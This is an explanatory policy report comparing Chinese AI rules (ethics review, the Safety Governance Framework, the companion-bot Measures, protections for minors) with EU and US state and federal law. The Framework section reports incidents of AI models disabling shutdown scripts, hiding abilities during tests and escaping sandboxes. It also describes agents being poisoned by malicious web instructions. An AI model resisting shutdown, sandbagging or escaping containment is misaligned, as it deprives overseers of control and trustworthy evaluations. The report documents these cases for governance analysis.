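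If a company carried on after a refusal, it would be in breach and the authorities could punish it under the statutes. The weak point is that the company appoints the committee and pays for it. To block its employer's most valuable project, a committee will need more independence than most company bodies have. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces this reliance on self-review to the general measures of 2023. However, institutions must enter their committees and listed projects in a national register and report on them every year, so officials learn of sensitive work long before a launch.

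The AI ethics review system is still new. In May 2026 MIIT started a pilot programme in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). In late August the ministry was still organising trials in several cities, the Beijing News reported.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

China's fullest official account of the dangers of advanced AI is in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. TC260, the standards committee behind the safety tests for chatbots, released the first version on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a translation by a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the purpose was to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. A new version has come out every September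 since.

#### Loss of control

In 2024 the committee treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added that such a system might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in the thinking behind the document. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also describes growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

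TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a box on incidents already reported by industry, in which models disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It names no developers, but similar incidents had been reported that summer. The Straits Times mentions that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had to investigate an intrusion in July by escaped OpenAI agents. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute.

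The preface to 3.0 also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. TC260 says AI already shows signs of this and calls for vigilance about whether humans can still predict and control its speed and direction. Elsewhere it proposes research into shared international norms for catastrophic risks.

Some of this language comes from Xi Jinping, the head of state, who told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the committee's principle on loss of control repeats that list almost item by item. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has good reason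 to welcome such statements. Still, Xi's public warning makes it hard to dismiss the concern as limited to a few engineers.

#### Agents and open models

Each discussion of risk gives more space to agents than it would have two years earlier. TC260 sorts agents' weaknesses into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. For example, an agent with access to a company's email might read a malicious instruction on a web page, store it as a fact and act on it the following week. The longest of the three appendices is a framework for managing the risks of agents. TC260 covers robots separately, including the danger that a fault in one machine spreads through a whole warehouse or fleet.

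Chinese companies lead the field in open models, but the committee's Version 3.0 favours neither open nor closed models in its list of risks. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The makers of closed models set the safety rules alone and in private, and outsiders can hardly audit the models. Version 3.0 also counts foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, though this has more to do with the trade dispute with Washington than with how models behave.

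#### What the Framework can and cannot do

The Framework contains no offences or fines, and it isn't even a numbered national standard like GB/T 45654-2025. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the Framework aims to increase consensus and improve the capacity to prevent risks.

The Framework does have some effect. The CAC guided the drafting, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over the subject. TC260, the committee that published the Framework, also writes the standards officials use to test models, so ideas can easily pass from one to the other. The 2025 edition introduced principles for grading risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes, and the draft standard on grading came out ten months later.

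China's testing of AI falls well short of its ambitions. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators. But in the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, points out that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

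### Agent policy, a benchmark and a planned law

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued a separate policy on agents. It says that developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Its list of security risks includes "operational loss of control", data poisoning and manipulated algorithms. The policy is an implementing opinion (实施意见) and, like the Employment Opinion, gives companies no new legal duty, although The Straits Times writes that the guidelines "require" these measures. A filing for a public agent still goes through the ordinary procedure.

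MIIT is building a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that one of the ministry's research centres invited companies and experts to help in July 2026. The centre plans to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and to cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for chatbots also lists 31 risks in five categories, which suggests that the benchmark will test for many of the same risks with better tools. It will include attempts to "jailbreak" models, which means using prompts to get around their safeguards. The published outline has no category for weapons or for loss of control, and it does not require laboratories to take part.

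All of this could change if China passes a general AI law. Caixin reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster work on such a law and announced separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethics rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Because that life cycle begins with research and training, such standards and rules could apply to a laboratory that has never released anything. For now this is a statement of intent, as Wang specified no thresholds, duties or dates. The justice minister had already promised faster research on AI legislation in March, and scholars at Zhejiang University published their own proposed text in October.

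None of China's main AI texts limits the release or export of model weights. The ethics measures apply to weights only through the project that produced them, and the Framework has no power to restrict them.

If China's government wanted to restrict the release of model weights, export law would be the obvious route. Since 2020 its catalogue of restricted technologies has required a licence to export certain AI techniques, including some for speech synthesis and personalised recommendation, but the 2025 version did not list the weights of general-purpose language models. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce began to examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese roots that makes AI agents, complied with export and investment rules.

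The United States briefly came closer to such a limit. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not on published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

### What Western law requires of developers

European and American laws on advanced models start from the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in operations. Chinese law doesn't use this measure. A run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for three months at typical efficiency. The count is a rough measure of ability, since a well-designed small model can outperform an inefficient large one, but a company can estimate the count before training starts.

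| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About 10²³ operations, for models that generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report at release, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
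| California, SB 53, large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, catastrophic risk assessments, regular summaries on internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| China | None based on computing power or revenue | Ethics review by subject, filing by type of public service |

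#### The European Union

The EU's duties for general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The lower threshold in the table comes from the Commission's guidelines and is only indicative. The higher threshold is set in the AI Act, and a model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its provider may try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the higher threshold as posing systemic risk.

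A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will, which can happen during training. It must then test the model, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds and protect the weights from theft. A voluntary code of practice lists four risks for every such provider to examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation requirements unless the model carries systemic risk. These rules also apply to Chinese companies that place a model on the EU market.

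Europe is in some ways as permissive as China toward a laboratory that releases nothing. The AI Act excludes models built solely for scientific research and does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market. A recital adds that the Act's duties for models should not cover purely internal use that is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The exclusion protects a model that never leaves the laboratory, but a developer preparing a release in Europe has to start its risk work beforehand.

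#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use.

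The statute limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

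Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework and must follow it. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so a company could openly publish a weak framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the closest any American state came to a ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and made the act similar to California's. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

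#### Federal policy

The federal government requires less than either state. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he has pressed Congress for a national framework to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's law stays in force unless a court or Congress sets it aside. Federal experts test some leading models before release, but under voluntary agreements with the companies.

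### Content in China, catastrophe in the West?

People who compare these systems often say that China regulates what AI says, while Western rules focus on the destruction it could cause, and much of this is true. The tests that can keep a Chinese model off the market cover matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, and none of the standard's five groups of risk is devoted to weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Zhao likewise describes the earlier Chinese rules as centred on content, algorithms and data. California, by contrast, requires large developers to write about the risks of weapons and of models escaping human control, and no state official checks how their chatbots describe the country's history.

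Chinese officials are interested in catastrophic risk, though the claim is sometimes taken to mean otherwise. The Framework covers deceptive models, autonomous cyberattacks and self-improvement in terms similar to those of a Californian safety report. But China has put its content rules into binding texts that require a test before launch, and most of its thinking on catastrophic risk into non-binding guidance.

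The ethics measures combine safety with political control. They make committees examine whether humans can control a system, but CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the August 2025 draft, summarizes the purpose as protecting both human life and the social order led by the Communist Party. The list of systems for outside experts to review likewise includes both systems that shape opinion and autonomous systems used in dangerous settings.

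Western controls on model development are also limited. California and New York do not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and both largely let developers set their own safety standards. The EU goes further, since it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk or take a model off the market. Western governments also regulate some content. For example, a 2025 US federal law requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes.

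To see the differences, suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to develop a model that gives expert help with engineering viruses, and lets only its own scientists use it.

- In Hangzhou, the company's ethics committee has to approve the project. The 2023 Measures do not apply, and outside experts may never see the plan.
- In Paris, the company can probably keep the model outside the AI Act's duties for as long as its use stays purely internal.
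- In San Francisco, the company needs no approval from anybody. It must have a public framework that covers internal use, send the state summaries of its risk assessments and report serious incidents.

Of the three jurisdictions, California would receive the most information about this model, but only China requires approval before the work can proceed. That approval comes from someone who works for, or at least with, the company. MIIT and the science ministry could bring in outside reviewers without waiting for the planned AI law, because the ethics measures let them revise the list of projects that need expert review whenever they see a need.

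## AI companions and users under 18

China's tightest limits on children's use of AI apply to AI companions. These are chatbots that play a person, such as a girlfriend, an older brother or a confidant, and continue the relationship from one conversation to the next. The Companion Measures ban offering anyone under 18 a companion that plays a partner or a relative. Minors may use other companions, but those under 14 need a guardian's consent. The Measures don't cover ordinary chatbots.

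Officials worry mainly about emotional dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. The second figure doesn't show that chatbots draw children away from people, since children who already find people difficult may be the keenest users.

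### What counts as a companion service

Article 2 of the Companion Measures covers a service that meets all of these conditions:

- it uses AI and is open to the public in mainland China;
- it simulates a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication;
- it offers continuous emotional interaction, which includes care, company and support through text, images, sound or video.

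The article then excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, learning tools and research tools, provided that they do not involve continuous emotional interaction. Press summaries tend to omit that condition, so the exclusion looks wider than it is. A homework app that involves continuous emotional interaction, for example, is not excluded. Strictly speaking, the exclusion is redundant, since a service without such interaction doesn't meet the definition anyway, but it saves makers of office software from having to argue that point with the regulator.

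The Measures do not specify how long or how often an interaction must go on to be "continuous", or whether the software has to remember the user. A customer-service bot that apologises warmly for a lost parcel has a human manner, but its interaction with the customer ends with the refund. A character that asks the next morning how the user's job interview went plainly interacts continuously. General assistants are the hardest to classify because they can do both.

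The rules can cover software that doesn't look human. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, written about an earlier draft, treats virtual pets as a borderline case that depends on how they interact with their owners. Under the final wording, a cartoon cat that talks like a sympathetic friend could well count as simulating a natural person, while a robot dog that only barks and wags its tail does not.

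### What Article 14 allows at each age

| | Under 14 | 14 to 17 | 18 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner or relative | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Other companion service | Only with the consent of a parent or other guardian | Allowed without a guardian's consent | Allowed |
| Minor mode | Yes, or other measures under state rules | Yes, or other measures under state rules | No |

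The ban on virtual partners and relatives applies to the provider, so a teenager who gets around it commits no offence under the Measures. A parent cannot waive the ban. It applies whether or not the content is sexual, so it covers a virtual grandmother who chats with a ten-year-old as well as a virtual boyfriend.

Article 14 gives relatives and partners as examples of the "virtual intimate relationships" it bans, but the list is open. The ban probably doesn't cover virtual best friends, because the next sentence of the article lets children under 14 use "other" companion services with consent, and few such services would be left if friends were banned too. A provider that markets a "soulmate" to 15-year-olds would be unwise to rely on this argument.

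**Minor mode** is a restricted version of the service. It must offer regular reminders of reality and time limits. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of how the child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. Unlike China's rules on online games, the Measures set no daily maximum or nightly cutoff, so the provider and the family decide the hours. The overview can show a guardian how long a child spent with a particular character, but Article 14 doesn't entitle the guardian to read what the child wrote.

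A provider has to know which users are under 18 to apply these rules. Article 12 says it must require users to register and give necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 14 also requires it to take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting their privacy. Once it identifies a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other measures under state rules. It must also offer a way to appeal, which matters most to adults whom the software has mistaken for minors.

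The Measures do not prescribe a method for checking age, so a provider may check identity cards, scan faces or infer age from behaviour. They also do not specify what happens if a 16-year-old gets past the checks with his mother's identity card. The ban has no written exception for honest mistakes. A provider with good checks could still argue that it took effective measures, but that would be hard for a provider that only asked users to tick a box.

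Two further provisions protect minors. Article 8 forbids providers to generate content for them that may stir up extreme emotions, encourage bad habits or lead them to copy unsafe behaviour. Article 17 requires providers to get a guardian's consent before processing the personal information of a child under 14. It also requires compliance audits of how providers handle minors' data.

### What providers owe every user

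The rest of the Measures protect adults too. Article 10 bars providers from making it their service's aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence. Article 8 also bans flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and emotionally manipulating them into unreasonable decisions.

An aim is harder to prove than an effect. An internal plan to increase the time lonely users spend in the app would be good evidence under Article 10. A user's complaint that he has stopped seeing his friends would fit better under Article 8, if someone can trace this to the companion's behavior.

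Under Article 13, a provider that notices extreme emotions in a user must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user clearly reveals an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces or has suffered a serious loss of property, the provider must step in with assistance and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. This applies to users of any age, so if a 40-year-old tells an AI companion that she has just sent her savings to a swindler, the company may call her emergency contact.

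Article 16 requires providers to protect data with encryption and access controls, and bars them from passing chats to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the person concerned clearly agrees. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history. Providers may not train models on chats that contain sensitive personal information unless a statute or State Council regulation allows it or the user gives separate consent, meaning consent to that particular use.

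The Personal Information Protection Law counts health, religious belief, finances and whereabouts as sensitive, along with *all* personal information about children under 14. So a company needs separate consent before training on almost anything personal that a 12-year-old writes. With a 15-year-old, it needs that consent for a message about his depression but not for one about his favourite football team.

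Article 18 requires providers to make clear that the user is dealing with AI. If someone shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice. A separate sentence requires a reminder about time for every two hours of continuous use. This applies to all users, although Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* both tie it to users who seem dependent. The service doesn't have to stop after the reminder.

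Article 19 requires providers to make leaving easy. When a user ends the session with a button, a spoken command or a keyword, the provider must promptly stop the service and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. A provider breaks this rule if its virtual girlfriend responds to "goodbye" by crying and asking another question, even if that response fits the character.

### When a safety assessment is due

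A provider must assess the safety of its companion service and send a report to the CAC's provincial office in any of the following situations under Article 22:

- it launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing product;
- new technology changes the service significantly;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service may pose a risk to national security or the public interest;
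- the CAC or another authority specifies a further case, or the CAC's national or provincial office tells the provider to carry out an assessment.

A company of any size needs an assessment when it launches an AI companion, and another when it reaches either user threshold. The thresholds probably mattered most for companions already running on 15 July 2026, since they had no upcoming launch to trigger an assessment.

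The report includes information on training data, emergency handling, the protection of minors and elderly people, complaints, and the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Provincial offices review the reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company on site. Article 22 does not require officials to approve the report. A companion built on generative AI still needs the ordinary model filing or registration, for which the provider must wait for an official decision.

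### Four hard cases

**A general assistant as confidant.** A 16-year-old talks to a general-purpose chatbot about his parents' divorce night after night. The developer built it to answer questions and gave it no character to play. Article 2 concerns the service a company provides, which suggests that the product's design matters rather than one boy's use of it. But the exclusion for question-answering tools doesn't cover continuous emotional interaction, and a regulator could say that the boy's conversations are just that. On the better reading, the assistant stays outside the Measures until its developer adds something that invites such a relationship, such as a named confidant who remembers the user's troubles and asks about them.

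If the regulator disagreed, the boy could still use the assistant in minor mode without asking anyone, because he is over 14. The outcome would be different if he asked the assistant to be his girlfriend and it acted as one for weeks, because the developer would then have trouble denying that it provides a minor with a virtual partner.

A tutoring app might have a character called "Teacher Lin" that makes jokes, praises effort and explains fractions. A personality alone does not make the character a companion, and encouragement that serves the lesson is part of teaching. But if the character also asks about quarrels at school, remembers them and sends a message on Sunday evening to say it has missed the pupil, the app offers continuous emotional interaction, even if the app store lists it as a tutor. A 12-year-old would then need a guardian's consent. Calling the character "Sister Lin" should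 not by itself make it a virtual relative, because Chinese children use family words for many people who are not family, but a storyline in which it is the pupil's sister would.

Many romance games let the player court a fictional character. If writers composed every line in advance and the game only plays them back, AI doesn't seem to be simulating a person, so the Measures probably don't apply. But if a model generates the character's replies and the courtship continues from day to day, the character is a virtual partner, even though the setting is fictional and the player knows it is a game. The studio then has to keep minors from using the character and can't rely on parents to block it.

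Sixth Tone reports that people in China already use companion apps to recreate relatives who have died. Under the Measures, no company may offer a bereaved 16-year-old a chatbot that speaks as her late mother, because it is a virtual relative. This holds even if her father and her therapist both think it would help. The ban also covers a chatbot that imitates a living parent who works in a distant city. A recording of the mother reading bedtime stories is allowed because it is not interactive. If the father sets up the chatbot himself, using an open model on his own computer, the Measures do not apply because he is not offering a service to the public.

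The daughter may use such a service at 18, but its provider cannot get consent from the dead person it replicates. The Supreme People's Court's guidelines forbid recognisable digital replicas of people without their consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). The Civil Code lets the spouse, children and parents of a dead person defend that person's likeness, reputation and privacy. A provider would therefore be wise to get the agreement of all of them before it builds the replica, since a grandmother who objects might otherwise take it to court.

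### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC published a draft of the Measures on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The final text is stricter than the draft on virtual romance for minors and more lenient in most other places.

| Matter | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | *Continuous* emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
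| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Prohibited |
| Other companions for minors | A guardian's consent up to 18 | A guardian's consent up to 14 |
| Simulating an elderly user's relatives | Prohibited | No ban |
| A user who speaks of suicide | A human takes over the chat, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
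| Training on chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent for chats with sensitive personal information |
| Two-hour reminder | Advice to pause | Advice to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Taken literally, the draft's definition covered nearly any friendly chatbot. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026), a quick commentary on the draft, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of the law firm Han Kun thought that "emotional interaction" might need further clarification. The word "continuous" and the list of exclusions partly clarify it.

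The final text adds a ban for minors, which reports have concentrated on, but it also drops a consent requirement. Under the draft, a 15-year-old who wanted a companion to talk to about football, or about being shy, needed a parent's consent, and now needs none. The draft also required minor mode for anyone the provider suspected of being a minor, while the final text refers to users the provider has identified as minors. That should put fewer adults in minor mode by mistake, but will probably leave more teenagers outside it.

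The draft barred providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives or other people with a particular connection to the user. Such simulations could be dangerous, because an old man who believes he is talking to his son may do whatever the voice asks. The final text drops this ban, although it does not allow virtual relatives for users under 18. Article 15 instead requires providers to guide elderly users towards healthy use, warn them prominently of risks and answer their requests for help. Article 6 encourages companionship for the elderly as a line of business, and some customers may want a simulated daughter who calls every evening.

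The draft required a person at the company to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of suicide. The final text still requires help but lets software provide it, a change that deserves more attention than it has received. Having staff ready to step in at any hour would be expensive for a service with millions of users, and a small company might not manage it, but a chatbot's mistakes are most harmful when a user is talking about suicide.

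### How providers reacted

The largest companies closed their companion features instead of adapting them. Sixth Tone reports that Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June 2026, two weeks before the Measures took effect. Alibaba shut down the one in Qianwen (also known as Qwen) on 15 July, with immediate effect. ByteDance ended the feature in its assistant Doubao on the same day, but gave users until 15 October to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang, before it deleted whatever remained. Several other apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen and began to require proof of identity.

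The Measures did not require these closures. Adults may still have virtual partners, and many of the people who lost one were adults. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when he disappeared. Some users deleted the apps in protest, and others fed their chat histories into rival products to bring their partners back. There was also a campaign to phone the authorities and the companies.

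ByteDance may have closed the companions in Doubao, though they were legal, because keeping them would have meant looking for minors, signs of dependence and two-hour sessions in a product that most people use for other things. Maoxiang is built around personalised characters and stories, so ByteDance can apply these duties there and argue that Doubao is an ordinary assistant. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that she did not expect the rules to hold companion services back substantially, because companies were already working on alternatives.

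Some companion apps were in trouble over sexual or vulgar content before the Measures, so the companies running them had reasons to leave the business well before July 2026. MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, and its product manager said that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the characters they created. In June 2025 the CAC's Shanghai office summoned the company behind another app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content that harmed minors.

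### Arguments over the Measures

#### Are the terms too vague?

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), an article in Sun Yat-sen University's journal, that the central concepts are poorly defined. They recommend a general definition with a list of examples. They also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, since it isn't clear who is responsible when one company supplies the model and another runs the app.

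Leaving "continuous" undefined is defensible because a precise definition would be easy to evade. If it meant seven days in a row, companies would make their characters unavailable one day a week. Technical standards can fill the gap later. On the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told 新华网 that regulators still had to refine the details and develop supporting standards. Until they do, companies bear the risk of misinterpreting the rule, and the July closures suggest that the biggest companies preferred not to take that risk.

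Dong and Wang also object that the Measures identify vulnerable people by age alone, and propose taking mental condition into account. The Measures allow a severely depressed 19-year-old to have a virtual partner but not a cheerful 17-year-old. The duties in Articles 13 and 18 do depend on a user's state of mind, but they apply only after the relationship has begun. However, testing users' mental health at registration would intrude on their privacy far more than asking their age.

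#### Age checks and privacy

To identify users under 18, a provider has to check adults' ages too. If a companion app does this with identity cards, it links users' legal identities to their private conversations. Inferring age from behaviour removes the need for an identity card, but requires software to analyse what users write.

Real-name rules already tie most Chinese accounts to a phone number, so age checks add less intrusion than they would in a country with anonymous accounts. But the number identifies whoever signed the phone contract, often a parent, so a serious age check has to establish who is using the phone. The restrictions on sharing chats and training on them limit the harm to privacy, although a leak from a companion app would still be worse than one from a shop.

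Under Article 13, if a teenager tells an AI companion that she wants to harm herself, the provider might call her parents. This is a problem because parents are sometimes the reason a child feels that way. The article lets the provider call an emergency contact, such as an aunt, instead of a guardian, but gives no guidance on how to choose.

#### What happens to lonely teenagers?

In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, the columnist Zhang (2026) argues that the rules take away one comfort without providing another, and would like policymakers to explore how to support people who need company. A 22-year-old designer told the Associated Press that AI gave her the patience she needed when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. A 15-year-old at a boarding school may need that support more and have fewer alternatives.

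Supporters of the Measures reply that this kind of comfort is the problem. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older people are more likely to become attached to AI because it is always available, endlessly patient and never disagrees. Someone used to such a companion may find it harder to cope with friends who are busy or cross. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told the Associated Press that Chinese regulators tend to act before a problem arises, and mentioned a few suicides by young people in the United States who had interacted with AI companions.

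The ban is narrower than this argument suggests. It still allows teenagers AI companions that don't act as a partner or relative, and Article 6 even encourages services that care for children. Lonely teenagers' losses depend more on the companies, which closed whole features and not only the romantic characters. Neither a survey of attitudes nor a handful of interviews with adults can establish whether these teenagers are better or worse off.

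According to the Associated Press, many Chinese people suspect that the government also wants more births and sees virtual boyfriends as an obstacle. The text of the Measures gives this little support, because it bans virtual romance only for minors, who are too young to marry, and leaves it legal for adults.

#### Foreign companion apps

Latham & Watkins think the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers abroad, because the text never mentions such providers. Jia and Long thought the draft could apply to them, because it covered services to the public in mainland China without limiting where the provider is based. The final Article 2 keeps that part of the wording, so their reading remains possible.

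The choice of reading makes a limited practical difference. A foreign companion that uses generative AI to serve the mainland public comes under the 2023 Measures either way, and the authorities can block it on that basis. On the narrower reading, they could not demand a minor mode or a safety assessment from a company in California, but they would find such a demand hard to enforce in any case. A 16-year-old who reaches a foreign app through a VPN (software that disguises a user's location) has no minor mode under either reading. Chinese companies that build companions only for users abroad fall outside the Measures too.

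### The draft on digital virtual humans

On 3 April 2026, a week before the Companion Measures came out, the CAC published draft measures on "digital virtual humans" that would extend the ban to characters with a human face. It invited comments until 6 May. Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) reports that the draft would require a prominent label on all content featuring digital humans and ban offering virtual intimate relationships to minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* also lists age verification among the requirements.

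The draft defines a digital virtual human as a figure in a non-physical world that simulates human appearance by means of computer graphics, image processing or AI, and has features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality. Either software or a live person may control it. This overlaps with the Companion Measures only in part:

- A boyfriend who exists only as text messages is a companion, but without a human appearance he is not a digital human.
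- A virtual newsreader is a digital human but offers no emotional relationship.
- A girlfriend with an animated face and generated speech is both, so her provider would have to follow both texts.
- An actor who courts fans live through an animated body is a digital human. Since a person does the talking, the Companion Measures probably don't cover the service.

The draft would add the most protection for minors in the last case, because it would stop a company from avoiding the ban by paying a person to operate the avatar.

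In *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026), Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, explains how the draft divides responsibility among technical suppliers, service providers, those who use a digital human in their own business, and the platforms that distribute the content. Between the provider and the business user, whoever actually controls the digital human bears final responsibility. Nobody may model a digital human on a particular person's face or voice without that person's consent, which would be another obstacle for services that recreate the dead.

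These rules are not yet binding. They were still in draft on 5 August 2026, when Chen urged the authorities to bring them into force soon, and no final version appears to have followed. Until one does, the Companion Measures apply to digital humans that offer continuous emotional interaction through AI, and the general rules on synthetic media, generative AI and labelling apply to the rest.

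## Children's use of ordinary chatbots, at home and at school

A 2025 survey found that 78.5% of Chinese minors used AI (Fang Zengquan, Wu Jingjing and Yang Shuyi, *移动互联网未成年人模式发展定位、存在问题与创新路径*, Beijing Normal University, 2026). No Chinese law or ministry rule sets a minimum age for ordinary chatbots. The rules that do apply are mostly general ones on children and the internet, which officials wrote with games and short videos in mind. Schools also have their own guidance.

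### What a chatbot company owes its young users

Article 10 of the 2023 Measures requires providers to take effective measures to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on generative AI or addicted to it. It sets no time limit and doesn't define over-reliance. A pupil who has a chatbot write every essay is surely over-reliant, but the article doesn't specify how a provider should detect this. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, call the clause vague and mention no later details or enforcement.

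The Personal Information Protection Law has more practical effect. It requires companies to get a guardian's consent before processing the personal information of a child under 14. Registering an account involves giving a phone number, so a 12-year-old needs a parent's consent to open her own. If she uses her mother's account, the company may never learn that a child is using it.

The State Council's Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace have been in force since 1 January 2024. Officials called them China's first comprehensive legislation devoted to protecting minors online, at a briefing that the Zhengzhou government has republished. Among other things, online services must:

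- promptly change content, functions or rules that may cause addiction in minors, and publish a yearly account of this work;
- offer a minor mode;
- set reasonable spending limits by age, and not sell minors paid services beyond their legal capacity;
- keep content that may harm minors off home screens, pop-ups and lists of trending topics.

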